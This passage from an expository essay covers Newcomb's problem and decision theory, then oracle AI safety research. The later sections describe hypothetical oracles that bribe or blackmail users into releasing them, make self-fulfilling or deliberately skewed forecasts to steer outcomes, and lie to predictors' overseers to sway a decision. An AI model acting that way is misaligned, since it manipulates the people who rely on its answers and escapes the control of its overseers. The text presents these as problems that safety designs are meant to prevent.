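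A follower of EDT can answer that Neal has compared people only within a city. Across many such cities, people who take one box are richer on average, because most of them live where box B is full. That is true, but taking one box does not move anyone to another city. This exchange repeats the original disagreement, so the example does not settle it, but it makes the causal side easier to see because the predictor's success no longer looks like insight into the individual.

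John Pollock argued for the same conclusion by supposing that the predictor relies on a single gene. If a test told you which variant you had, you would take both boxes whatever the result, so he saw no reason to do anything else without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that these are different decisions, because your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before you know the test result. Pollock would have to assume that EDT is wrong to treat this difference as irrelevant.

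Neal thinks people resist Pollock's argument because a real predictor would not rely on one gene. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in their religion, their food and the books they have read. A predictor with access to the library's records or the bowling scores might do quite well there, and no chooser could trace all the connections between those records and her own reasoning. He thinks she should take both boxes whatever the connections are, so she does not need to trace them. If he is right, the chooser has to know what sort of mechanism is at work, but not its details.

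### A copy of the chooser

Neal does not think that grouping people could predict their choices with 99.99% accuracy. Some choosers waver, and what they do may depend on whether they recall a certain memory or a pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that a predictor could be right about them only by simulating their thoughts in detail.

Lewis had described simulation, or an atom-for-atom replica, as the perfect example of a predictive process. Neal thinks that Lewis and others overlooked a consequence. On a functionalist view of the mind, anything that works in the same way as a person's mind is conscious, so the simulated chooser has the same experiences as the real one. While you stand in front of the boxes, you can't tell which of the two you are. The graph depends on the answer:

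If you are the real chooser: your choice → which boxes you take home

If you are the simulation: your choice → prediction → what is in box B

If you are real, taking box B alone costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking it alone puts a million dollars in the real box. With an even chance of being either, the expected causal effect of taking one box instead of two is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

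So CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. CDT does so even if the chance of being the simulation is far below a half, as long as it is above 1 in 1,001, the point at which the two effects balance.

The result depends on the simulation caring about the real person's winnings. If it doesn't, the second effect is irrelevant to its choice, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who, for all she knows, is the real person. The simulation must also be conscious. Otherwise, anyone who is conscious knows that she is real, and Neal would treat the case like prediction from groups.

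One may also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the chooser cannot be sure that the boxes have already been filled. Neal accepts that someone could say this, but he thinks it would mean that no Newcomb problem has a nearly perfect predictor. The common feeling that taking one box must be right when the predictor almost never errs would then be no evidence for EDT, in his view.

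That conclusion relies on his claim that only a simulation could be so accurate. Neal doesn't prove this claim, but it seems plausible for people who satisfy his requirement. A philosopher who has defended taking both boxes for thirty years might be predictable without a simulation, but she doesn't satisfy the requirement. She would know that her views were easy to look up, so, like Cassandra's student, she could work out that box B was empty.

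Simulating a person that well may be impossible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown physical state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would choose the same way. But Neal points out that a predictor could copy a computer program exactly, run it on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and be right every time. He leaves open whether the correct choice for such a program is the same as for a person.

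If the simulations are imperfect, the predictor might run three and predict the majority choice. Neal calculates that the chooser then does best by taking one box with probability of about 0.99983 and both boxes otherwise. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

### A shared decision procedure

A simulation is one way for a chooser's manner of deciding to affect the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues represent the general case with a mechanised causal graph, which has extra variables for the rules that determine the ordinary ones. One of these is the chooser's decision rule, meaning what she would do in each situation she might face. In a slightly simplified form, the graph is:

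rule → choice → winnings

rule → prediction → winnings

The graph also has room for a third theory. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, recommends choosing as if you were settling what your decision procedure does wherever it operates. On the graph, the three theories perform different operations:

- EDT conditions on the choice. The choice is evidence of the rule, and the rule is evidence of the prediction, so it favours one box.
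- CDT intervenes on the choice. This erases the arrow from the rule to the choice, so the choice has no connection with the prediction, and CDT favours both boxes.
- FDT intervenes on the rule. Both the choice and the prediction change, so it favours one box.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who always take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who always take both get $11,000.

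FDT also recommends leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. CDT and EDT take what she sees as given, but FDT evaluates her decision rule as if she had not yet looked. It recommends acting as though she had bound herself beforehand to take one box on seeing the million. All three theories would have recommended that commitment if she could have made it, because it would have raised her expected winnings from about $11,000 to about $990,000.

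MacDermott and colleagues also remove a defect from the transparent version, in which a chooser who reacts against whatever she sees can make every prediction about her false. In their version, the predictor asks only what she would do if she saw the million, and fills box B if she would take it alone. This question has an answer even for a contrary chooser. She would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves box B empty. She then takes the empty box alone, which does not falsify the prediction, because it covered only what she would do if she saw the million.

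Nothing so far requires an unusual kind of causation. Someone who applied CDT to rules instead of acts would also take one box, since the rule causes the prediction in the ordinary way. This version of CDT differs from FDT when two agents with identical source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Physically altering one agent's rule would leave its twin's rule unchanged, so CDT recommends defecting even when it is applied to rules. A follower of FDT instead supposes that the same code produces a different result everywhere, which would also change what the twin does. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical intervention, and they admit that nobody can yet explain how to discover its effects by observation or experiment. This is a serious gap, because a follower of FDT may be unable to find out what she needs to know.

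The graph also assumes that the predictor responds to the chooser's own rule. This assumption fails for a predictor that looks only at membership of a large group, because its prediction about a member would stay the same if she changed how she decides.

### How far the predictor follows the rule

Sjölander treats this as a question of measurement. His graph has an arrow from the chooser's decision theory to the prediction, and the strength of that arrow determines which theory does better. He asks which theory a policymaker should choose if they could make a whole population follow it, perhaps through education, and wanted to maximize people's average winnings.

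If everyone followed CDT, they would all take both boxes. If everyone followed EDT, and the predictor were accurate enough, they would all take one. Let c be the chance that the predictor announces "both boxes" when the policymaker imposes CDT, and e the chance when the policymaker imposes EDT. The average winnings are then:

CDT: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − c)

EDT: $1,000,000 × (1 − e)

CDT does better if c − e, which Sjölander calls Δ, is less than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. For other prizes, the threshold is x/z, the sure prize divided by the uncertain one.

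The threshold is very low. Suppose that teaching people CDT raises the chance of a "both boxes" prediction from 50% to 50.2%. Each person gains $1,000 from the second box but loses $2,000 on average because the million is there less often. A predictor that worked only from age, sex and education would make the same predictions as before the teaching. Many of them would now be wrong, and people who followed CDT would be $1,000 better off. But if the predictor could observe eye movements or brain activity that depended on how people reason, Δ could be close to 1, and people who followed EDT would be far richer.

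So two predictors with the same past record can support opposite conclusions about which theory a population should learn. We can't work out Δ from the record alone, because it doesn't show what the predictor would do if somebody changed how people decide. The sceptics are right that stipulated accuracy is not enough to settle this question.

The policymaker acts before the prediction, like someone who becomes disposed in advance to take one box, so the result does not show what to do when the boxes are already in front of you. Sjölander also assumes that people have correct beliefs about the averages they should compare under their theory.

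### Two games or one

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem is underspecified in a different way. They claim that people who take one box and people who take two are playing different games, and that the usual wording does not determine which game it means.

Let y be the choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to break up their joint probability:

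P(y, g) = P(y) P(g | y)

P(y, g) = P(g) P(y | g)

In the game that matches the first line, the predictor sets P(g | y), its accuracy about each choice, and you set P(y), so you should take one box. In the game that matches the second line, the predictor sets P(g), the chance of each prediction, and you choose independently of g, so you should take both.

Wolpert and Benford prove that you cannot always be free to choose independently of the prediction while the predictor is free to set its accuracy. Suppose you take both boxes with a probability of 3/4, whatever the prediction is. The predictor is then equally likely to have predicted "both boxes" whether you take one or two. If it predicts "both boxes" 60% of the time, it is right 60% of the time when you take both and 40% of the time when you take one. The two rates must add up to 100%, so they cannot both be 90%. Because the same conflict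 arises at almost any level of accuracy, Wolpert and Benford call the assumption that the predictor is perfect a red herring.

Neal objects that the second game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. People who take both boxes accept that the prediction and the choice are correlated, and deny only that the choice causes the prediction. Both claims can be true of a single situation if the prediction and the choice have a common cause, as with the barometer. Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that their solution does not mention causation, which they regard as controversial. But without causation they cannot distinguish a choice that is *uncorrelated* with the prediction from one that merely does not influence it, so they mistake one game for two.

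### When an ordinary common cause is not enough

In most of the mechanisms so far, an earlier state of the chooser explains why the prediction and the choice agree. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti 2009) describes a game that physicists could set up in which this kind of explanation is hard to maintain.

Alice is in Amsterdam with a long row of sealed boxes, and Charlie is in Brisbane with a matching row. Each box has a red button and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and destroys the other marble. For every pair of matching boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and calculates

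F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

where Alice's colour comes first. Alice wins $1 million if F is above 2.8. If she prefers not to play, she gets $1,000.

Suppose that each box already contains its two marbles, with numbers that have nothing to do with which buttons people will press. Write a and a′ for the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles, and b and b′ for Charlie's. One pair of boxes then contributes

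ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

If Charlie's numbers are the same, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Every pair therefore gives 2 or −2, and over many boxes the average should not exceed 2. But when the boxes contain suitable pairs of entangled quantum particles, F is about 2.83, and almost everyone who plays wins the million.

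This is Bell's theorem, named after the physicist John Bell. It rules out the sort of common cause that explains the barometer, in which an earlier event fixes both results and has no connection with what the experimenters decide to measure. Cavalcanti considers four explanations that remain:

| What lies behind the results | Highest F that CDT allows Alice to expect |
|---|---|
| The choice at one end affects the distant result directly | 2.83 |
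| The choice affects the particles' earlier state | 2.83 |
| An earlier cause fixes the numbers and is also correlated with the buttons people will press | 2 |
| The correlation has no cause | 2 |

The third explanation, which Bell called superdeterminism, makes the boxes work like Newcomb's predictor. The numbers suit the buttons Alice will press, but pressing different ones would not change them. Under CDT, she therefore averages over the numbers without regard to her choice, which gives an expected value of at most 2, so she should take the $1,000. CDT recommends this however many winners she has seen, because the common cause already explains why they won. Cavalcanti is less sure about the fourth explanation, but thinks it leads to the same result. EDT uses only the observed correlations and recommends playing.

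He does not claim that the game is exactly Newcomb's problem, but it satisfies Neal's requirement unusually strongly. Alice cannot learn the hidden numbers and defy them, because opening a box destroys its marbles. In the real experiment, anyone who could read the hidden variables could send signals faster than light.

Few physicists believe in superdeterminism, but Cavalcanti argues that even a slight belief in it should make a follower of CDT bet against quantum mechanics. If she gives it a probability of 1%, her expected value of F is at most 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 2.83, or about 2.82, and the host can move the winning line to just above that. This step does not work as it stands, because the prize depends on whether F crosses the line, not on its expected value, and an explanation of this kind would be true of all the boxes or of none. Alice should think it 99% likely that F will be about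 2.83, so she should play, since playing is worth about $990,000 to her. To make her decline, the host would instead have to raise the payment for *not* playing to, say, $995,000. Cavalcanti's conclusion survives, because she would then decline a game that almost everybody wins, but she would lose little money by doing so if her doubt is small.

The game shows how much CDT depends on the mechanism. Although the four explanations predict the same observations, a follower of CDT may have to decide which one is correct before she can bet.

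### Two meanings of "infallible"

A predictor's mechanism matters even more if the predictor has to be infallible. The predictor's report, like the slip in the sealed envelope, might be right only as long as nobody interferes with it, or it might be right however it got there.

Let F be the predictor's report and A the chooser's act, each equal to 1 for box B alone or 2 for both boxes. Suppose some state S of the chooser fixes both, so F = S and A = S. The report is then right every time. Now suppose somebody erases each report and tosses a coin to replace it with 1 or 2, without telling the chooser. The act still equals S, so the new reports match the acts only half the time. The predictor therefore has no influence on the acts it predicts.

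A report that stayed right no matter who wrote it would be a cause of the act, just as a slip with that power would be a cause of the weather. The chooser in Newcomb's problem never hears the report, so it would have to influence her through something like a device in her brain that receives it and steers her. Whoever wrote the report would then control her choice. CDT would still rank taking both boxes higher, since her act wouldn't influence the report, but she could take both only if the report predicted it.

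A perfect record cannot separate the two meanings, but the coin toss can. If m is the share of tossed reports that turn out to be right, then

m = ½ P(A = 1 | do(F = 1)) + ½ [1 − P(A = 1 | do(F = 2))]

and the report's average influence, which is the difference between the two interventional probabilities, equals 2m − 1. It is 0 if half the tossed reports are right and 1 if all of them are. If 70% are right, writing "box B alone" instead of "both boxes" raises the chance that the person takes one box by 40 percentage points. An average of 0 would not quite prove that the report influences nobody, because some people might follow it while others did the opposite.

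A predictor that saw the future could stay right even if a stranger forced the chooser's act. But people could make any predictor's report wrong by interfering with both the act and the report. For example, one person could write "box B alone" on the slip while another forces the chooser to take both boxes.

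## AI systems meant only to predict, from 2012

An oracle AI does nothing in the world except answer questions, and people would build one to read its answers, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which hides its report from the person it is about. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level. They were concerned that a far more intelligent system would have great power over the future and that its goals might be flawed. They therefore examined the oracle design and found that even this restricted approach raises considerable difficulties.

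One difficulty is that people act on the answers, so an AI with no network connection can still move money if investors follow its forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is perfectly confined and can affect the world only through its answers. The AI might still persuade its users to release it, for example through bribery or blackmail, or give answers whose later consequences lead to its release.

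Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them, so removing all influence would defeat the purpose. The harder task is to let the answers influence people without letting the oracle choose the outcome of that influence.

### Effects, selection and training

A system's answer can have effects that played no part in how the system produced it. For example, a low reading on a harbour barometer can keep fishing boats at home, though the barometer contains no information about boats.

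A system selects answers for their effects if it compares what would happen after each possible answer and gives the one whose result it ranks highest. Suppose an oracle calculates that giving the founder a forecast of 0.8 would make her start-up's outcome harder to predict than giving her 0.9, and it gives her 0.9 for that reason. It is then steering the start-up, even though its forecast is correct.

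If training favours systems whose answers make events easier to predict, it rewards selecting answers by their consequences. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to compare consequences.

Abram Demski's 2019 parable of the Predict-O-Matic describes a machine that learns to predict as accurately as possible. An intern worries that the machine could become more accurate by making self-fulfilling predictions. An engineer replies that it does not work that way, because it only reports what it expects to observe.

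The engineer may be right about how the machine produces an answer, but that does not determine what training will do to it. Suppose one version slightly overestimates the risk that banks will fail, and its readers withdraw their savings. The banks then fail, so this version appears more accurate than one without the bias. If the company keeps the more accurate version, it keeps the biased one. Neither version took the effects of its answers into account, but one that did could be more accurate still, and the same training would favour it.

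A company could train a predictive system only on events from before the system existed. Its answers could not have influenced those events, so manipulation would not improve its score during training. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that such a system might still start to manipulate once people use it and it can detect that its answers affect what happens. Competition between companies could also favor manipulation, as training can, if customers choose the system with the best record.

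### Stable and optimal forecasts

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named two different results that training can aim for when predictions affect outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply the names to probabilities. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q, and let f be the reaction function, as in the example of the bill in parliament. Then a forecast p\* is

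- performatively stable if p = p\* gives the highest value of S(p, f(p\*)),
- performatively optimal if p = p\* gives the highest value of S(p, f(p)).

A prediction p\* is stable if no other number would have scored better against the true probability that p\* brings about. To be optimal, p\* must score at least as well as any other number when each is scored against the true probability it would itself bring about.

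A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best, on average, only by reporting her real probability. Squared error, where smaller errors score better, is one such rule, and the logarithmic rule that developers use to train language models is another. Under any strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones, which the 1954 papers proved exist for continuous reactions. Perdomo's 2025 method of announcing forecasts partly at random is meant to achieve stability on average, not the best score. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, a forecaster can reach stability by learning alone, while a forecaster seeking optimality also gains from steering.

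For the bill, f(p) = 0.40 + 0.30p, and the honest announcement is 0.571. The expected squared error of announcing p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.40 − 0.50p + 0.40p²

This is smallest at p = 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. But if the newspaper announces 0.625, the bill's real chance of passing is 0.5875.

| Announced | Real probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.2482 |
| 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.2449 |
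| 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.2438 |

The expected error is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first term measures how unpredictable the vote is, and is largest when the chance of passing is 0.5. The second measures how far the announced number is from the true chance. Announcing 0.625 instead of 0.571 makes the vote slightly more predictable, which lowers the first term by 0.0026, and raises the second by only 0.0014, so exaggerating reduces the expected error.

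The advantage is less than 0.5% of the error. Two newspapers using the two strategies would each need to make tens of thousands of similar forecasts to tell the difference from luck. A human editor would therefore be unlikely to discover it, but an AI system trained on millions of cases might.

A little more influence makes the problem much worse. If legislators followed the forecast more closely, with f(p) = 0.40 + 0.40p, the honest announcement would be 0.667. But the newspaper would score best by announcing that the bill is certain to pass, even though one such bill in five would fail.

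For reaction functions that are straight lines with a slope below 0.5, the best-scoring announcement (unless it is 0 or 1) satisfies

p − f(p) = slope × (p − 0.5)

For the original bill, this gives 0.30 × 0.125 = 0.0375, the gap between 0.625 and 0.5875. A forecaster with any influence of this kind therefore announces the true probability only if that probability is exactly 0.5. When the slope is above 0.5, the best announcement is always 0 or 1.

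Oesterheld and colleagues proved much more general results. For every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction function has only one self-consistent forecast, and a different forecast scores better. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and varied distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both self-consistent and optimal. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reaction functions, the best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

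### Whether a better scoring rule would help

If an event has only two outcomes and the designers know a limit on how steep the reaction function can be, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to honest as they like. However, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule that achieves this must make the stakes vary enormously between different probabilities. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained with such a rule might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

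When there are three possible outcomes, as when a bill can pass, fail or return to committee, designers cannot choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like for every reaction function up to a given steepness.

Even a scoring rule that produced honest reports would leave the AI to choose among them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where announcing a probability of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that probability correct. The expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An AI choosing among these three by score alone would avoid 60% but have no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its collapse.

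Changing the training method can work better than changing the score. Engineers who keep correcting the forecast to match how often bills pass will arrive at 0.571, while engineers who try many announcements and keep the one with the lowest error will arrive at 0.625. Both methods use squared error, but the first never rewards a forecast for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, several methods of the first kind lead to self-consistent forecasts or come close. Prediction markets in which each trader has little weight do the same. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, where the process ends depends on where it started.

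### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose asking the oracle what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the event and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards. The reward is

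R = I × S

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 otherwise.

Since the oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, it does best by reporting what it expects to happen if its answer is hidden. A message that tricked somebody into releasing the oracle would earn no reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cares only about this reward and cannot tamper with the automatic scoring, but not that it has good intentions.

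For the bill, the oracle would say 0.52, which is correct only until a newspaper prints it.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, the company made a fixed profit. If the forecast was public, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company's fixed profit was 6 and the network publicly forecast 6, the company made 7.8. The only correct public forecast for that company was 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

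The method limits what people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment will work, they have to try it even when the answer is hidden, or the automatic system will have no result to check the answer against. They also must not ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might foresee this and predict what will happen after people read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so it learns slowly if answers are rarely hidden.

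Heitzig objects that the question rests on a false premise. People who ask an oracle something intend to read the answer, so "if I never learn this" doesn't describe their situation. This objection is strong when they want a number to publish, as with the bill, but matters less when they want a warning. Engineers who read that a dam would probably fail if nobody saw the forecast can reinforce the dam, which makes the forecast useful even though the dam holds.

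Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". A short answer leaves little room for a persuasive message, but it can still be self-fulfilling. If the oracle is rewarded for naming the share that will rise most this week, investors who buy the share it names may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

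People also cannot safely get around the length limit by dividing a question between oracles. If they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, and ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the oracles can together send any of 1,024 messages. Two halves that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination.

### Predictors that compete

The engineers at the dam also need to know what would happen after each possible repair. Hudson notes that a forecast affects events through what people do in response to it. If people ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take, the predictor no longer needs to account for the effects of its own forecasts. But it may then give false forecasts to influence which action people choose, a problem Othman and Sandholm found in decision markets.

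In an example that Hudson takes from them, a decision-maker has two options. Option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time. She asks one predictor about both, chooses the option with the better forecast, and scores the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, she chooses A, and its expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

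If it claims that A has only a 20% chance and tells the truth about B, she chooses B, and its expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The lie improves its score because B's failure is easier to predict than A's result.

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. With two honest predictors, each expects a net score of 0 whichever option the decision-maker chooses, so neither gains by steering her towards B. She then goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. If one predictor claims 20% for A and the other honestly says 50%, she still chooses A, and the liar expects to lose:

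(0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8) − ln 0.5 = −0.22

Hudson proved that under zero-sum scoring, when no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker gets honest forecasts for the best option and chooses it. Among scoring methods that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. Treating all outcomes alike is important because nobody then has to write the decision-maker's values into the score.

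The proof assumes that all the predictors have the true probabilities. Two real systems may have different information, and the decision-maker may follow the more optimistic one even when the other has evidence of a hidden fault in the dam. The mechanism also gives predictors little incentive to be accurate about options she will not choose. She can improve those forecasts by choosing partly at random, and Hudson shows that she can always leave unacceptable options out of the random choice.

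The list of options must be detailed, or the predictors can still influence any choice it leaves out. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to go to. By predicting that he will not enjoy his lunch, a predictor could influence him to order something cheap. Adding every dish makes the list much longer, but he can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half to keep, so a million options would take about 20 comparisons.

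Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. In ordinary training, the learning signal deliberately included the forecasts' effect on the decision. Those models became more accurate about the actions they influenced the decision-maker to choose but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept improving. The method also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. In some runs, the competing forecasts came from one model with different parts randomly switched off, so they disagreed, but zero-sum training still worked. Hudson suggests testing more complex environments next, especially with real data.

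The method suits a single decision-maker who can commit to a rule. It would be hard to apply to the bill, because the newspaper does not control how hundreds of legislators respond to its forecast.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to train a predictor that has no preferences about the effects of its answers. They call the design Scientist AI (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). The predictor learns from a fixed set of records that keeps facts separate from what people have said. For example, a record might state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the earth accelerates upwards. The predictor has to explain why someone would say this, without treating the claim as true or learning to imitate it.

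The predictor treats its own published answers as interventions. People can ask it for

P(bill passes | do(announce 0.625))

and it should answer 0.5875. The do-notation matters because an announcement can change the future but gives no new information about the past, just as jamming a barometer's needle says nothing about the air pressure. The predictor therefore needs causal knowledge of how people react.

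Training must not reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. The company in Demski's parable would break this rule if it kept the gloomy version because its published forecasts came true. If people later observe what an answer led to, they may add the observation to the records for a future predictor, but they must not use it to adjust the present one.

Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a self-consistent number q:

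q = P(bill passes | do(announce q))

For the bill, this gives 0.571. If several numbers satisfy the equation, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no number does, it can publish the one that comes closest. It also withholds any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The scaffold therefore does select answers for their effects, but it uses criteria that people have set and can check.

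Bengio and colleagues illustrate a predictor without preferences using a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor with a preference for position 5 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. The marker would then tend to move towards 5, and every announced probability would still be correct.

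To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues require that swapping equally likely futures makes no difference to a disinterested predictor. Here, left and right are mirror images around 0, so a predictor that announces a 75% chance of moving right from position 3 must announce a 75% chance of moving left from −3. A predictor pulling the marker towards 5 fails the test because it would raise its announced chance of moving right at both positions. But a predictor pulling the marker towards 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image, a limitation Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

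Their main theorem is about imperfect predictors that training might produce on the way to the ideal one. It sorts predictors into narrow bands by how badly they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

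For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. "Dangerous" here means that using the predictor with the safety check in place raises the risk of the specified harm by more than a set limit.

The inequality is easy to prove once C and R are defined, but it is hard to show that they are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training includes no signal that points towards harm, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each, the predictor would have to approve 10,000 messages that it should have blocked. If each mistake had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

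They say that the theorem does not assume independence, and that independence would probably not hold in practice. A single false belief, such as that a certain flattering tone is harmless, could make a predictor approve all 10,000 messages. R could then be much larger than the example suggests. Nobody can calculate R or C directly for a real system.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, or several predictors interacting. The design also has practical drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues have not provided a finished method for turning raw text into suitable records, and their predictor does not start from an existing language model. They suggest fine-tuning one on the new objective to gather evidence about the approach.

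### Answering with a set of probabilities

In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold has to choose when several announcements are self-consistent. Heitzig wants to remove this choice by having the oracle answer with a set of probabilities. A reader may narrow the set down and act on any part of it. He therefore asks for a set C that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from her doing so:

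C = {f(C′) : C′ is part of C}

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event if the oracle's answer is C′. "Part of C" includes the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. If several sets satisfy the equation, the oracle reports the smallest.

For the bill, the construction starts with the oracle giving no answer. The probability is then 0.52, so the set includes 0.52. Announcing 0.52 raises the probability to 0.556, so the set includes 0.556 too, and repeating this step adds numbers that approach 0.571. If the oracle may answer only with intervals, and announcing an interval never causes a stronger reaction than announcing the numbers in it would, then the answer is the whole interval from 0.52 to 0.571. Heitzig proved this for any continuous reaction function that never falls as the announced number rises.

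The smallest set exists even when reactions jump. The proof uses the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which does not require the continuity that the 1954 proofs needed. In the example where the stadium closes when a riot seems likely, no single number is correct, but the oracle can answer "0.1 or 0.9". The chance of a riot is 0.1 if the city closes the stadium on hearing this, and 0.9 if it does not.

In the start-up example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Heitzig supposes that the start-up has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, and the numbers continue down towards 0.1. They would rise towards 0.9 only from above 0.8, which they never reach. In his numerical model, the smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated values up to 0.4, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9.

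The founder would therefore never hear that her start-up could have a 90% chance of success if everyone believed in it. Heitzig offers another version, the smallest set that also includes every self-consistent number. In this example, it runs from 10% to 90%. If the oracle announced that range, the chance of success would be about 41%, so the answer would be correct but would hardly help the founder plan.

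Heitzig thinks designers face a real choice between these versions and have to make it in advance. His method prevents the oracle from choosing which number to announce, but the designers' rule is still not neutral in its effects. The first version leaves the start-up with at most a 0.4 chance, while a scaffold that could choose a single number might announce 0.9 and make it true. Whether that would be better depends on whether people want an oracle to bring about outcomes for them.

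The method also needs a predictor that can estimate how people would react to many answers that are never announced. Only the announced answer has an observable result, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the others. If the predictor chose its estimates for their effects, the resulting set would be biased too. He therefore suggests training the predictor only for accuracy and giving it no feedback based on which set the search chooses.

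### From proofs to real systems

The proofs concern idealised predictors. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function, Hudson assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and Heitzig takes the reactions to every possible answer as given. The experiments by Armstrong and O'Rourke and by Hudson used simulated worlds, in which the researchers wrote the reactions themselves. They show that the incentives can work as intended there, but they did not test systems that the public uses.

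Bengio and colleagues recommend testing their assumptions on any system someone builds. One proposal is to train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by how well they meet the training objective, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.
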